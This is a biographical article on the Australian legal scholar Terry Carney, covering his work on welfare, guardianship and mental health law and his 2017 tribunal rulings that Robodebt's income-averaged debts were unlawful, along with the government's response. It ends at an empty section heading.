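# Terry Carney: welfare law scholar, tribunal member and critic of Robodebt

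## Training, university career and work on welfare, guardianship and mental health law

Terry Carney is an Australian legal scholar and an Emeritus Professor at the University of Sydney Law School. Since the early 1970s he has taught and written about social security, the guardianship of adults who cannot manage their own affairs, and compulsory psychiatric treatment. For nearly forty years he sat part-time on the federal tribunals that review welfare decisions. People outside his field know him mainly for five decisions he made as a tribunal member in 2017, in which he ruled that debts raised under the automated government scheme known as Robodebt had no legal basis.

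Centrelink pays social security, from unemployment payments to pensions, for the Australian government. Someone who disagrees with a Centrelink decision can ask for merits review, in which a tribunal considers the facts and the law afresh and can replace the decision with its own. A court reviewing the legality of a decision considers only whether the official acted within the law, and if not, it usually sends the matter back for another official to decide. The Social Security Appeals Tribunal (SSAT) reviewed the merits of welfare decisions until 2015, when the government merged it into the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT).

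Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015, and the Department of Human Services, which then ran Centrelink, automated it in 2016. The scheme used income averaging: the department took a person's earnings over a long period from tax office data, divided them evenly across the fortnights, and treated the result as what the person had earned in each one. If someone earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and lived on unemployment payments for the second half, averaging would show earnings of $500 a fortnight all year. The person would then appear to have had undeclared earnings while out of work, and to owe a debt. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, reports 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, and notes that fewer than one in ten of the department's clients had the steady income that the method assumed. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a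 class action settlement of about $1.87 billion (Australian dollars), which included $751 million in refunds and the cancellation of outstanding debts. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million. Carney gives the total cost to the government as $2.3 billion at one point and $2.4 billion at another.

### University career

Carney took an honours degree in law and a graduate diploma in criminology at the University of Melbourne, then a doctorate at Monash University, according to his author note at AUSPUBLAW, a blog on Australian public law. The Conversation dates the doctorate to 1980. His old school, The Geelong College, listed his posts when it reported his 2015 national honour. According to its list, he was a senior teaching fellow at Monash from 1972, a lecturer from 1974, a senior lecturer from 1981 and an associate professor from 1987. He moved to Sydney as a professor in 1991,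 where he was head of department from 1992 to 1995 and Director of Research from 1999 to 2010. He took emeritus status in 2011. He has also held a visiting research professorship at the University of Technology Sydney.

Part of Carney's work at Sydney was training researchers. In *Graduate Research Seminars* he complained that Australian law schools had given little thought to the form and content of postgraduate study, which had become noticeable only in the mid-1970s. The university gave him its award for research supervision in 2005.

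### Social security

One recurring problem in his writing on welfare is whether people who depend on social security law can find out what it entitles them to. By the 1980s, governments had amended the original Act so often that few people could follow it, and the Social Security Act 1991 replaced it. According to Services Australia's *Government simplifies Social Security Act*, the new Act was written in "clear English" and had a reader's guide, but it still ran to more than 1,000 pages and made no significant change to policy.

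According to his author note at AUSPUBLAW, Carney oversaw the writing of this Act. No independent account confirms this, and Services Australia does not mention him. The Geelong College gives a more exact description, listing him as "Principal Scholarly Adviser" to the Social Security Advisory Council on the Act from 1988 to 1992, and as chair of a working party. The two descriptions are consistent if "oversaw" means that he led a group advising on the text. Neither source describes him as its drafter. The role fits his other interests at the time, since he sat on the board of the Centre for Plain Legal Language from 1991 to 1996. It also means that when he ruled on Robodebt, he was applying a statute he had known since before Parliament passed it.

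The other problem is what happens to a legal entitlement when the government attaches conditions to it and pays private organisations to manage them. Unemployed people must look for work, attend appointments and report on both, and can lose money if they don't. In the late 1990s the government handed employment services to contracted companies and charities. Carney and Gaby Ramia examined this change in *From Rights to Management* (2002). Its subtitle refers to contract and to "new public management", which means running public services with private-business tools such as competition and performance targets. In his 2026 lecture text, Carney writes that the penalties of those years were notoriously harsh, and that features built into the outsourced network, which he, Ramia and other researchers had identified, made matters worse.

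Later evidence supports him on the penalties. An independent expert panel concluded in 2018 that most of them were unwarranted and that the system should concentrate on the very small minority who wilfully broke the rules. That finding gives less support to his claim about outsourcing, because a public service can also penalise people too readily. Carney also made a political objection in a working paper on "work-first" welfare reform, which the policy library APO lists among his publications. He called putting any job first a radical position that Australia had largely failed to debate. He thought the government wanted to widen the pool of workers as the population aged. His general book on the field, *Social Security Law and Policy*, appeared in 2006.

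### Guardianship and supported decision-making

An adult with a severe intellectual disability or a brain injury may be unable to manage a bank account or consent to an operation. Guardianship law lets a court or tribunal appoint someone to decide for them. The appointment can protect the person from neglect or fraud, but it also takes away rights that other adults have, so it matters who makes it and on what evidence. Carney traced the Australian laws to North American experience, especially Alberta's Dependent Adults Act of 1976, in *The Limits and the Social Legacy of Guardianship in Australia*, an article from his Monash years that Cambridge University Press put online in 2025.

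Australian states departed from their models in the 1980s by creating specialist guardianship tribunals, whose members came from several disciplines. Reformers elsewhere left guardianship to the courts. In *The Adult Guardianship Experiment* (1997), Carney and his frequent collaborator David Tait compared the work of the tribunals in New South Wales and Victoria with studies of courts, most of them overseas. They argued forcefully that the Australian experiment had succeeded. The effect of the forum is hard to separate from other differences in such a comparison, because a court in another country applies a different statute and can call on different services. Carney was also a tribunal member, so he knew the system from the inside and may have been sympathetic to it.

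Carney was also concerned with what happened after a hearing. With Tait and Kirsten Deane he studied the guardianship of young people with a disability, including sterilisation and the less restrictive options open to families. That concern appears in the subtitle of *Young people and guardianship* (1995): "A ticket to services or a transfer of rights?" In *Challenges to the Australian guardianship and administration model* (2003), he still considered the tribunals uniquely successful but thought their reputation depended on other agencies. Once a tribunal has made its order, a public trustee may control the person's money for years, and an official guardian may take the role when nobody else can. A fair hearing does little for the person if those bodies then provide poor, impersonal service.

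Supported decision-making goes further by helping a person with a cognitive disability make their own decisions, instead of appointing someone to decide for them. A supporter might explain two places to live, visit both with the person, and help them tell the housing provider which they prefer. Carney co-wrote *Diversity, Dignity, Equity and Best Practice*, a 2023 report for the Disability Royal Commission, the national inquiry into violence, abuse, neglect and exploitation of people with disability. According to APO's summary, the researchers aimed to understand what such support meant in people's lives, identify the elements that any person with a cognitive disability would need in any setting, and find the main difficulties of putting it into practice.

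Related studies examined those difficulties among the supporters. One looked at how parents help adult children with intellectual disabilities to explore their preferences and the consequences of a choice. Another assessed whether training in an evidence-based method changed how supporters behaved, and an article from it is titled *Paternalism to empowerment: all in the eye of the beholder?* The doubt in that title is serious because whoever explains the options can steer the answer, and an informal supporter, unlike a guardian, may have no tribunal supervising them. This work is also in some tension with the 1997 book, because tribunals should need to appoint fewer guardians if support works well. Carney has continued this research with a project on supported decision-making for people living with dementia and acquired disability.

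### Mental health tribunals

The problem is harder with psychiatric patients, because mental health law allows doctors to treat people who refuse. Much of Carney's writing is about such compulsion. His *Drug Users and the Law in Australia* (1987) dealt with the commitment of drug-dependent people for treatment, a policy dating from the nineteenth century, and a 2006 book covered the involuntary treatment of anorexia nervosa. In *Pushing the boundaries*, he, Tait and Fleur Beaupert describe mental health law as traditionally concerned with liberty, meaning protection from wrongful detention, and as offering less to patients who complained that they could not get proper care. Test cases in North America had improved some services, but the results were uneven.

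Tribunals have to deal with both complaints because they review whether compulsory treatment should continue. Carney and his colleagues studied tribunals in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, with an Australian Research Council grant that ran from 2005 to 2008. Beaupert and Vernon, two of the research team, explain that the Law and Justice Foundation of New South Wales and the three tribunals were partners in the research. An early article, *Mental health tribunals* (2007), argued that fieldwork was necessary because words such as "fairness" or "the most therapeutic outcome" have little concrete meaning until someone knows the conditions in which a tribunal works.

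For the resulting book, *Australian Mental Health Tribunals* (2011), the team analysed the tribunals' files to see how cases moved and how they ended. They also sat in on hearings and interviewed patients, carers, tribunal members, psychiatrists, lawyers and lay advocates. In the *Otago Law Review*, John Dawson (2012), a law professor at the University of Otago, called the book an outstanding example of the presentation of such research, though slow to start.

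Many of the hearings observed were short, averaging about 20 minutes, and a New South Wales tribunal might get through 15 or more in a day, many by telephone. Few patients had lawyers, senior clinicians often stayed away, and the tribunals discharged very few people. Dawson considered the bind facing patients who disputed their diagnosis one of the book's most striking findings. The tribunal would normally reject the denial, because all the medical evidence contradicted it, and might then take it as a lack of insight, which helped to satisfy the other legal tests for compulsion. Carney and his co-authors wrote that the patient "sometimes seems to be treated as an exhibit". Dawson asked how it could be otherwise, when speech and conduct are the main means of assessing mental illness and there is usually no psychiatrist on the patient's side.

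It is debatable how much the low discharge rate proves, because file counts and observation cannot establish whether many of the patients should have been released. Dawson also noted that clinicians release many more patients in the days just before a hearing, perhaps because they would otherwise have to justify keeping them. The evidence on process is stronger, since twenty minutes is little time to test a psychiatrist's account, hear the patient and consider the alternatives, whatever the right result may be.

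The team wanted the tribunals to have more money so that they could spend more time on each case. It also wanted better access to lawyers and a wider jurisdiction that would let members examine whether a treatment plan was adequate. In a companion article, also called *Mental health tribunals* (2011), Carney and Tait favoured a flexible procedure closer to a case conference, in which the participants discuss the person's clinical and social needs along with the legal question. This might well produce better care, but it might also make it easier for everyone to overlook the question that only the tribunal is there to answer, which is whether the state should be compelling the patient at all.

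*Property Management Orders in the Mental Health Context* (2008) used the same fieldwork to examine orders that give someone else control of a patient's finances. It suggested that guardianship legislation might need some reform to suit people with a mental illness.

### Law reform

Carney's best documented inquiry was a review of child welfare law and practice in Victoria. Two state ministers appointed an independent committee of four, chaired by Carney, in November 1982. According to Public Record Office Victoria's *Child Welfare Practices and Legislation Review Committee*, the ministers asked for guiding principles, recommendations on services and a draft of new legislation. The committee delivered a three-volume report in 1984, and Victoria passed a new Children and Young Persons Act in 1989. Find & Connect's *Child Welfare Practice and Legislation Review, Victoria* describes the "Carney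 Report" as a catalyst for change. A senior official said in 1985 that the report had moved the state's policy from a needs to a rights perspective.

*The Three Rs in Child Welfare*, which seems to refer to this report, objected that the committee had invoked the principles of "social justice and equity" without being able to say what they were, when scholars had failed for centuries to define either. The objection has some force against a principle standing alone, but less here, because the committee also had to turn its principles into draft legislation, where a court could give them definite content.

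According to several biographical notes, including the one at The Conversation, Carney also chaired state inquiries on adult guardianship and health law. The list from The Geelong College has him as a member, not chair, of the Victorian Committee on Law and the Intellectually Handicapped (1980–82) and the Victorian Health Legislation Review Committee (1986–87). The notes may condense his record or refer to bodies missing from the list. His national posts are clearer. He chaired the National Advisory Council on Social Welfare in 1986–87 and the Australian Institute of Family Studies, a federal research body, from 1990 to 1995. He was also a founding director of the National Children and Youth Law Centre and stayed until 2002.

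### Recognition

Carney was president of the International Academy of Law and Mental Health from 2005 to 2007, after serving as its secretary general for three years and organising its 2003 congress in Sydney. In 2015 he became an Officer of the Order of Australia (AO). The citation, which Federation Press reproduces, is for distinguished service to higher education, to the law and social welfare, and to national and international legal organisations. Robodebt was then still a pilot, so the honour does not reflect his later criticism of it. The University of Sydney's health law research centre named the Carney Public Lecture after him, and he gave the first one in December 2025, on failures in Australian social services.

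The Council of Australian Law Deans (CALD) gave Carney a Lifetime Achievement Award in 2026. The citation covers his work in public law, social security, mental health law and legal education, and his "pivotal role in exposing the illegality of the Robodebt scheme". Nickels (2026), in *Emeritus Professor Terry Carney AO honoured with CALD Lifetime Achievement Award*, credits him with nearly a dozen books and more than 250 refereed journal publications, and reports that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme cited his work 118 times.

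## Tribunal service and the five rulings of 2017

### How a welfare appeal worked

Anyone who disputed a Centrelink debt first had to ask Centrelink for an internal review by an authorised review officer. If the officer upheld the debt, the person could appeal to the SSAT or, from 2015, to the AAT's first tier. Either side could then ask the AAT's second tier to review the merits again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide *Learning from merits review* says that merits review should be simpler and more approachable than going to court, but that the outcome still binds the agency.

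*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou 2024), a speech by the AAT's president, describes first-tier hearings as private and inquisitorial. The tribunal member questioned the person appealing, who was the only party in the room, and the AAT did not publish the decision. At the second tier, both sides had to attend and argue their case, and the AAT usually published the result. Privacy was one reason for the difference, since a welfare appeal can depend on details of someone's health or relationships. But because first-tier decisions were unpublished, when the department lost there on a point of law, the public would normally hear of it only if the department chose to appeal, since the person who had won had no reason to.

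According to The Canberra Times, Carney's last appointment to these tribunals ended in September 2017. Accounts of his career don't give the date of his first, but nearly 40 years of service puts it in the late 1970s. He was working with the SSAT by 1978, when he and Elizabeth Marshall wrote a report on its procedures in Victoria. At the time, the tribunal read each person's file before deciding whether to invite them in. In a trial that year it invited people routinely, and the share of decisions it set aside (cancelled) rose from 10.3 to 33.3 per cent. Carney credits this research with making hearings routine from late 1978. The finding is relevant to Robodebt appeals, where the file might contain little more than a tax office figure.

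By 2017 the first tier was under strain. Carney (2018), in *The New Digital Future for Welfare*, reports that welfare and child support appeals had risen by 44 per cent in five years while the number of members fell by about a third. The share of decisions set aside had dropped from 27 to 20 per cent over a decade, although he thought stricter rules for disability pensions explained much of the drop. He was more critical of the internal review that preceded an appeal. Officers' decisions could give people the impression that Centrelink had checked their income for every fortnight, when it had only divided an annual total. Most people had little idea how Centrelink was supposed to calculate their payment.

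### The argument against an averaged debt

The AAT did not publish the reasons for Carney's rulings, and his 2018 article is the fullest public version of their argument. The slides for his later talk, *Run-away Robodebt Train Derailed*, summarise it in a few lines.

Centrelink must calculate working-age payments, such as the Newstart allowance for unemployed people, from gross income in each fortnight. A person can earn a small amount without losing any of the payment, and above that threshold the payment falls by a set share of each extra dollar. Credits that build up in fortnights with low earnings can also offset later income. Carney found nothing in the legislation that allowed Centrelink to use a notional average instead of actual fortnightly income.

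The royal commission was slightly less absolute, finding that some provisions allow averaging in limited circumstances, according to a summary of its report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released. Officials had also used averaging occasionally before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the person's income was steady. This qualification does not justify the scheme, which used averages without such evidence.

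The argument next relies on section 1222A of the Social Security Act 1991, under which an overpayment is a debt only if a specific provision makes it one. Section 1223 does this for the difference between what a person received and what they were entitled to receive. Centrelink therefore had to know the person's entitlement, which depended on fortnightly income, before it could calculate a debt. A separate Act authorised Centrelink to match its records against tax data and to act on the results after giving 28 days' notice. Carney read that Act as leaving the ordinary rules in place, because the only new debt it created was for overpayments during the notice period.

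On what should happen if nobody can establish the fortnightly income, Carney relied on *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security*, a 1984 decision of the Full Federal Court. In an ordinary lawsuit, the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The judges in *McDonald* held that neither Centrelink's predecessor nor the pensioner carried such a burden, because a welfare decision-maker has to become satisfied about the facts. Justice Woodward reasoned that if a tribunal has considered everything and still cannot decide, the result depends on the decision under review. A tribunal that doubts whether changed circumstances justify cancelling a pension has not become satisfied that it should cancel, so the pension continues. But if the question is whether the person ever qualified, the doubt counts against the pensioner.

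Carney applied this to debts. Raising a debt is a new decision, so a decision-maker who cannot be satisfied that the debt exists, and of its size, must leave the person with no debt. He took the term "practical onus" from Robin Creyke, another tribunal member and law professor. The onus is practical because Centrelink does not formally have to prove anything, but its claim fails without the evidence.

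A reasonable objection to this is that workers should know what they earned, and Justice Woodward also accepted that a tribunal may draw an unfavourable inference when someone fails to produce evidence that only they are likely to have. Carney's answer was largely practical. The debts could go back to 2010, some employers had since closed, and until late 2016 Centrelink's own website told people to keep pay slips for only six months. Centrelink had legal powers to demand records from employers and banks, but had stopped using them under Robodebt. This answer is very strong for old debts but weaker for someone who ignored a letter about last year's wages and still had the pay slips, although even then their silence would not show what they had earned in any one fortnight.

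Carney also invoked the Briginshaw principle, from a 1938 High Court case. The civil standard of proof is always whether something is more likely than not, but a more serious allegation needs stronger evidence to meet it. Justice Dixon warned in that case against relying on "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences". An alleged debt to the government carries a stigma and can affect a person's credit standing, and applicants to some professions may have to disclose it. Carney thought it "inconceivable" that an average could pass the test. The principle strengthens his argument but isn't essential to it, because an average is poor evidence of a variable income on any standard.

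Carney illustrated this last, mathematical point by comparing averaged income with average rainfall, which cannot show whether a particular year brought drought or flood. The earlier example of the worker who earned $13,000 in half a year and then lost the job shows how the error becomes a debt, if we assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | 13 fortnights on benefit, no work |
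|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | none payable | $0 |
| Reduction implied by the average | none payable | $200 |

The average is $400 above the threshold, so the system would calculate that the person should have received $200 less in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of $2,600, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The average also understates their earnings while they were working, but this does not cancel the error, because they were not receiving a benefit then. The department would normally have added a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which Kyrou says it had no justification for charging, bringing the total to $2,860.

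Carney also cites five real cases from the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme, in which better income information reduced the debts. Two debts, of $3,777.43 and $5,874.53, fell to zero. The other three fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21, from $2,914.20 to $610.07 and from $1,441.64 to $267.51. The Ombudsman chose these cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how large the typical error was. The department's own 2014 analysis, done before the scheme began, is better evidence of how common errors were. It found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff reached manually.

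Carney has not changed his view of the law since. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), he again identifies the use of averages, the reversal of the onus and the failure to apply the right standard of proof as the errors that together left the debts without supporting evidence.

### The five rulings

Carney gave his first ruling on 8 March 2017 and the other four later that year. Some accounts put the first in April, but the royal commission uses the March date. So did Bill Shorten, then minister for government services, when he told parliament about the "series of five" decisions in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

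Before deciding the March case, Carney used a power in the AAT's legislation to require the department to answer particular questions of law, and invited it to take part in the hearing. According to Kyrou, the department sent written submissions but did not attend. The submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney later wrote that, in his experience, the department never mentioned the legal basis for its debts at the first tier, and was "elliptical at best" when he directed it to make submissions.

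Carney concluded that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt, and he set the department's decision aside. He then had to choose what to replace it with. In the 2018 article he explains that a member could declare that there was no debt, but this might mislead people, because Centrelink could still investigate properly and raise a new one. The member could also adjourn to look for the pay records, or order Centrelink to obtain them. In a 2007 pension case, a Federal Court judge had encouraged the AAT to use such investigative powers. Carney thought that first-tier members had neither the time nor the employers' contact details to find the records themselves, and that waiting for Centrelink would delay the decision.

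He preferred to send the case back with directions, and did so in March. He directed the department to use its legal powers to obtain fortnightly salary records and to recalculate any debt from them, without averaging. This was a careful solution for the individual, who might well owe a smaller amount, as three people in the Ombudsman's examples did. But it also returned the matter to the department with no published explanation of why the original debt was unlawful.

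Other members reached similar results. The royal commission counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which members were not satisfied that the department's figures were accurate, because it had used averaging for all or part of the debt. In about 114 others, members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case.

The 114 cases are weaker support for the scheme than their number suggests, because they don't amount to a competing view of the law. According to The Canberra Times, the commissioner found that the members in those cases, unlike Carney, had not considered the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. Some of the results may still have been right, since a person with a steady job would have had much the same income every fortnight.

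Lower totals also appear in accounts of the scheme. While the royal commission was still sitting, Shorten told parliament that Carney had identified 210 cases over three years, all decided on questions of lawfulness and all in the applicant's favour (transcript in Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*). In comments that the University of Sydney (2023) published after the commission had reported, Carney referred to 220 rulings "invalidating" Robodebt. He was most likely counting something narrower than the commission did. Its 431 decisions cover a longer period and include some in which a member found the evidence for one debt inadequate without ruling on the method. Shorten later used a figure of 424, close to the commission's total.

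### Why the rulings changed nothing

The Department of Human Services neither appealed against the March ruling nor stopped averaging other people's incomes. One of its lawyers reviewed the ruling, found no error of law and concluded that there were no grounds for appeal, and a more senior lawyer agreed. The department's national manager of appeals later accepted before the royal commission that this amounted to an admission that Carney was right.

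The department argued in its defence that AAT members had not uniformly rejected the practice. This argument has some merit, because one member's decision does not bind another, and a large agency cannot rewrite its procedures each time it loses a case. But social security law required the department's secretary, its most senior official, to have due regard to relevant AAT decisions, and nobody told the secretary about these rulings. The department also did not tell members hearing later cases about them. The royal commission found that this breached the department's duty to act as a "model litigant", a government policy that requires agencies to deal fairly with the people they oppose. Some of the disagreement the department relied on may have existed only because it had not told members about the earlier rulings.

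Officials noticed that they were losing cases. One email among the exhibits of the Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) has a subject line about a third case set aside at the first tier, followed by "now there's a fourth!" By 18 May 2017, the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, had received a summary that included Carney's March ruling. InDaily's *Robodebt* (2023) reports evidence that another departmental lawyer told staff to keep using the scheme despite an AAT ruling against it.

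In early 2018 one of Carney's decisions reached Renée Leon, the new secretary. She asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not, because it had relied on the information it had at the time. By Leon's account, Musolino later defended the scheme by arguing that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. The royal commission rejected this argument because the best available evidence can still be too weak to support a decision, a situation Justice Woodward had addressed in *McDonald*. It strongly criticised Musolino's advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

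Carney's explanation is that the government "gamed" the AAT by never appealing a loss to the second tier, where the ruling would have become public. The best evidence for this comes from May 2018, when another first-tier decision went against the department. Internal advice recommended against challenging it because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. The Department of Social Services dropped an appeal that had already begun.

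The evidence for such a motive in March 2017 is weaker. The royal commission found that neither department had a system for identifying important AAT decisions and reporting them to senior officials, and it blamed a culture in which staff did not reflect on serious challenges to the scheme. Neglect could explain the first few missed appeals, but it becomes much less plausible as the losses reach the hundreds. Whatever the motive, the department benefited from not appealing.

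Carney has said that acting on his decisions might have limited the harm to "a few hundred people". That figure might be right for the people who had reached the tribunal by March, but it is too low for everyone who had received a debt. The department had planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, compared with about 20,000 a year under the old manual process, and the Ombudsman knew in 2017 that the scheme was affecting tens of thousands of people. Debt appeals to the AAT alone rose by 967 that year, from 3,387 to 4,354, and most people with a debt never appeal.

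He was right, however, that it was a good moment to stop. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department had paused the automated system in January 2017 to fix problems with the way it dealt with people, and restarted it after the Ombudsman reported in April. The March ruling came during that pause. If the department had followed it then, it would have had to reconsider tens of thousands of debts, and most of the 526,000 people the scheme eventually pursued would probably never have received a debt.

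## Leaving the tribunal and making the case in public

### The end of the appointment

Carney gave his fifth Robodebt ruling in September 2017. It was probably the decision that the National Anti-Corruption Commission dates to 7 September, about a man who had worked for eight employers during the periods in dispute. The department had raised debts of $9,342 against him in October 2015. When it recalculated them as Carney had directed, they came to $551.19, and it refunded the $5,730.81 the man had overpaid.

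In the same month, Carney learned by email that his own appointment was over. Crikey, an Australian news site, describes the email as short and blunt, and reports that he had a day to clear his desk. Nobody gave him a reason. According to ABC News (2023), the royal commission heard that Cabinet had rejected his bid for another term. He told the commission that this "came as a surprise". But he had earlier told Crikey that he had sensed it coming, and had paused to look around the room after what he suspected was his last hearing.

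Some critics saw this as punishment. After the royal commission reported, Crikey wrote that Carney "was made to pay" for his March ruling. It noted that Andrea Treble, another member who had found flaws in Centrelink's calculations that March, had also gone by September. But Crikey's reporting also supports the less personal explanation that the Coalition government was replacing experienced members with political allies, however those members had ruled on Robodebt. Crikey counted 65 former Coalition staffers, candidates and politicians among the replacements, many of them without legal qualifications. One senior member lost her post in 2017 after newspapers attacked her for granting a visa.

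Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, found too little evidence to infer that Carney and others lost their positions as "part of an attempt to prevent scrutiny of the Scheme", The Canberra Times reports. That seems right, because to punish Carney for his rulings, Cabinet would have had to know about unpublished decisions that nobody had reported even to the department's secretary. In March 2017 an appeals manager did tell a deputy secretary about a different adverse decision, just before she was due to meet the minister. Ministers may have heard that the department was losing cases, but that doesn't show that Cabinet singled out Carney. Political patronage is the better supported explanation, because it doesn't require anyone in Cabinet to have known about his decisions and it also explains why members who heard other kinds of case lost their posts.

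Carney later said he was "actually pleased" not to be reappointed. He would otherwise have stayed until March or April 2018 and then resigned to speak publicly. His first article on the scheme came out around that time, so by his own account a renewal would have delayed his public case against it by some months.

### What he added to the public argument

Carney was not the first lawyer to question the scheme's legality in public. In July 2017, while Carney was still on the tribunal, the barrister Peter Hanks QC made it the subject of the National Lecture on Administrative Law in Canberra. Hanks argued that there was "at least a possibility" that the scheme contradicted the debt provisions of the Social Security Act, and suggested that someone test it in the Federal Court. Nine officers of the Department of Human Services had registered for the conference. One of the department's general counsel,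 Maris Stipnieks, emailed a running commentary to Musolino, the chief counsel, during the lecture. Musolino told the secretary, Kathryn Campbell, that none of the criticisms were new, and Campbell wrote "Noted Thanks" on a printed copy of the message.

Carney's article *The New Digital Future for Welfare* appeared in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum* in March 2018. He was far more certain than Hanks, and he could report as an insider that tribunal members had been rejecting averaged debts. Carney began with a Senate committee's recommendation that Centrelink resume responsibility for obtaining people's fortnightly earnings, and argued that Centrelink had never lost it. He added to this legal argument a case based on distributive justice and good administration.

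He summarised that case for Austaxpolicy, a blog on tax and welfare policy. Centrelink had previously followed up only about 7 per cent of mismatches with tax data, and had obtained pay records before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, it pursued all of them and left recipients to find the records. Casual workers were the least able to do so, because they might have had a dozen jobs, some with employers who had underpaid them. Many would simply pay out of fear or embarrassment. The government expected the scheme to yield $2.1 billion, and Carney called much of this an unlawful "tax" on the vulnerable. He was extrapolating from the Ombudsman's few illustrations, but he was probably not far wrong about the scale, since the government later had to refund $751 million.

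By the end of April, Carney (2018) was now asking, in *Robo-Debt Illegality*, a post on AUSPUBLAW, how a breach of the law could last nearly two years in a country proud of its system for reviewing government decisions. In 1977, before most of that system existed, the High Court had quickly struck down a similar illegality in *Green v Daniels*. Part of his answer was that the tribunal's success in individual cases made a court challenge harder. People normally have to use up their tribunal appeals before they can go to court, and those who appealed a Robodebt tended to win, so few still had a case to bring. He still thought that legal aid commissions and the free legal services of large firms should have done more. Welfare rights groups had the expertise, but a public campaign could put their government funding at risk.

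He borrowed the American term "administrative non-acquiescence" to describe an agency accepting a ruling in one person's case but leaving the policy unchanged for everyone else. He proposed as remedies publishing tribunal reasons, requiring the Ombudsman to obtain and publish the legal basis of any new programme, and funding advocates without making the money depend on their silence. In 2018 he also published *Vulnerability: False Hope*, about vulnerable social security clients.

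An article in the *Alternative Law Journal*, online by December 2018 and usually dated 2019, expanded the post. It has almost the same main title, but its subtitle refers to "seven veils". Carney (2018), in *Robo-debt illegality*, listed seven safeguards that had failed:

1. There were no standards to stop a government rushing automated decision systems into use.
2. The Ombudsman and the Audit Office were not diligent enough.
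3. Centrelink lacked ethical standards of administration and did not behave as a model litigant.
4. First-tier tribunal decisions were unpublished, so an agency could lose quietly and carry on.
5. Legal aid and welfare rights bodies lacked secure, independent funding, and Centrelink could settle any promising test case.
6. Too few private lawyers and civil society groups were able to bring test cases in their place.
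7. Politicians and parts of the media tolerated breaches of the law when the victims were on welfare.

The list is more useful as an inventory than as an explanation, because it doesn't rank the failures. Several of them also depend on each other. For instance, lawyers will find it harder to bring a test case if nobody can read the decisions that would help them identify one.

Carney's writing from this period, beginning with the March article, mistakenly treats Robodebt as a case of "machine learning". A machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and even its designers may be unable to explain a particular result. Robodebt applied a fixed averaging rule that anyone could check with a calculator. The error does not affect his legal argument, which would be the same if a clerk had done the division by hand. But it makes the first item on his list less convincing, because standards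 for learning systems would not obviously have caught a scheme whose faults were simple arithmetic and a misreading of the Act.

### The replies

The Department of Human Services responded to the March article with a press statement. Its media staff had drafted a sentence claiming that the department "strictly adheres to legislation" and refutes any claims to the contrary. Stipnieks, standing in for Musolino, suggested instead that it "strongly refutes" any claim that it had acted inconsistently with the legislation. The suggested wording dropped the direct statement that the department was following the law and left only a firmer-sounding denial. Neither version included a legal argument.

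Centrelink had also said that nothing about the scheme was inconsistent with the legislation. Carney replied that this had the test backwards, because a debt existed only if the Act created it. When the government added that it had not changed how income was assessed, he agreed that the law had not changed but said that Centrelink was not applying it.

Carney thought the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation had either failed to ask whether Robodebt was lawful or not pressed the question properly, and he called this "an unforgivable mistake". The Ombudsman defended the report. Later evidence suggests that Carney was wrong to doubt that the office had asked, but right that it had not pressed hard enough. Legality was one of the main issues in the investigation, and the office obtained legal advice from the Department of Social Services dating from 2014 and 2017. The two advices conflicted, and the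 department sent them with a misleading explanation of why. The acting Ombudsman then accepted the department's position against the investigating team's recommendation. The deception makes "unforgivable" look too strong, though Carney could not have known about it in 2018.

In March 2018, lawyers for the Department of Human Services used the published report to defend averaging to Leon, the new secretary. They pointed out that the Ombudsman had not found the practice unlawful. This argument was circular, because the Ombudsman had accepted the view of the department responsible for the policy.

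### The March article inside government

The media staff sent Musolino the article on 3 April 2018 because of a reporter's questions. The Guardian covered it the next day, and Leon wrote "for advice pls" on a printed copy. She told the royal commission that she first became aware then of a question about the scheme's lawfulness. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks she was mistaken, because a month earlier she had received Carney's September ruling, along with advice on whether averaging was defensible.

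On 23 April the department's specialist lawyers answered the article in a memo, using the same "best available evidence" argument that Musolino gave Leon at one of their monthly meetings. In June Musolino recommended inviting the Ombudsman to do another review, which she expected to confirm that the system was operating legally.

The Department of Social Services took the article more seriously. The royal commission found that the article and another tribunal decision against averaging prompted the department to seek advice from Clayton Utz, a large law firm. In August 2018 the firm delivered a draft advice concluding that the law did not permit the scheme's use of averaging. Holmes considered that the department should at least have immediately asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for advice. The department left the Clayton Utz advice in draft and did not act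 on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department either finalise such drafts within three months or record why it had not.

The Solicitor-General did not advise against the scheme until September 2019, more than a year after the draft. In November, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

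Carney later found it "gratifying" that officials had noticed his work and tried to do the right thing. In his view, mid-level public servants were concerned, but their superiors and politicians "squashed" them. The Clayton Utz episode fits this account reasonably well, but events at the Department of Human Services do not, because the specialist lawyers below Musolino supplied the bad argument and she passed it to her superiors.

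### The Amato orders

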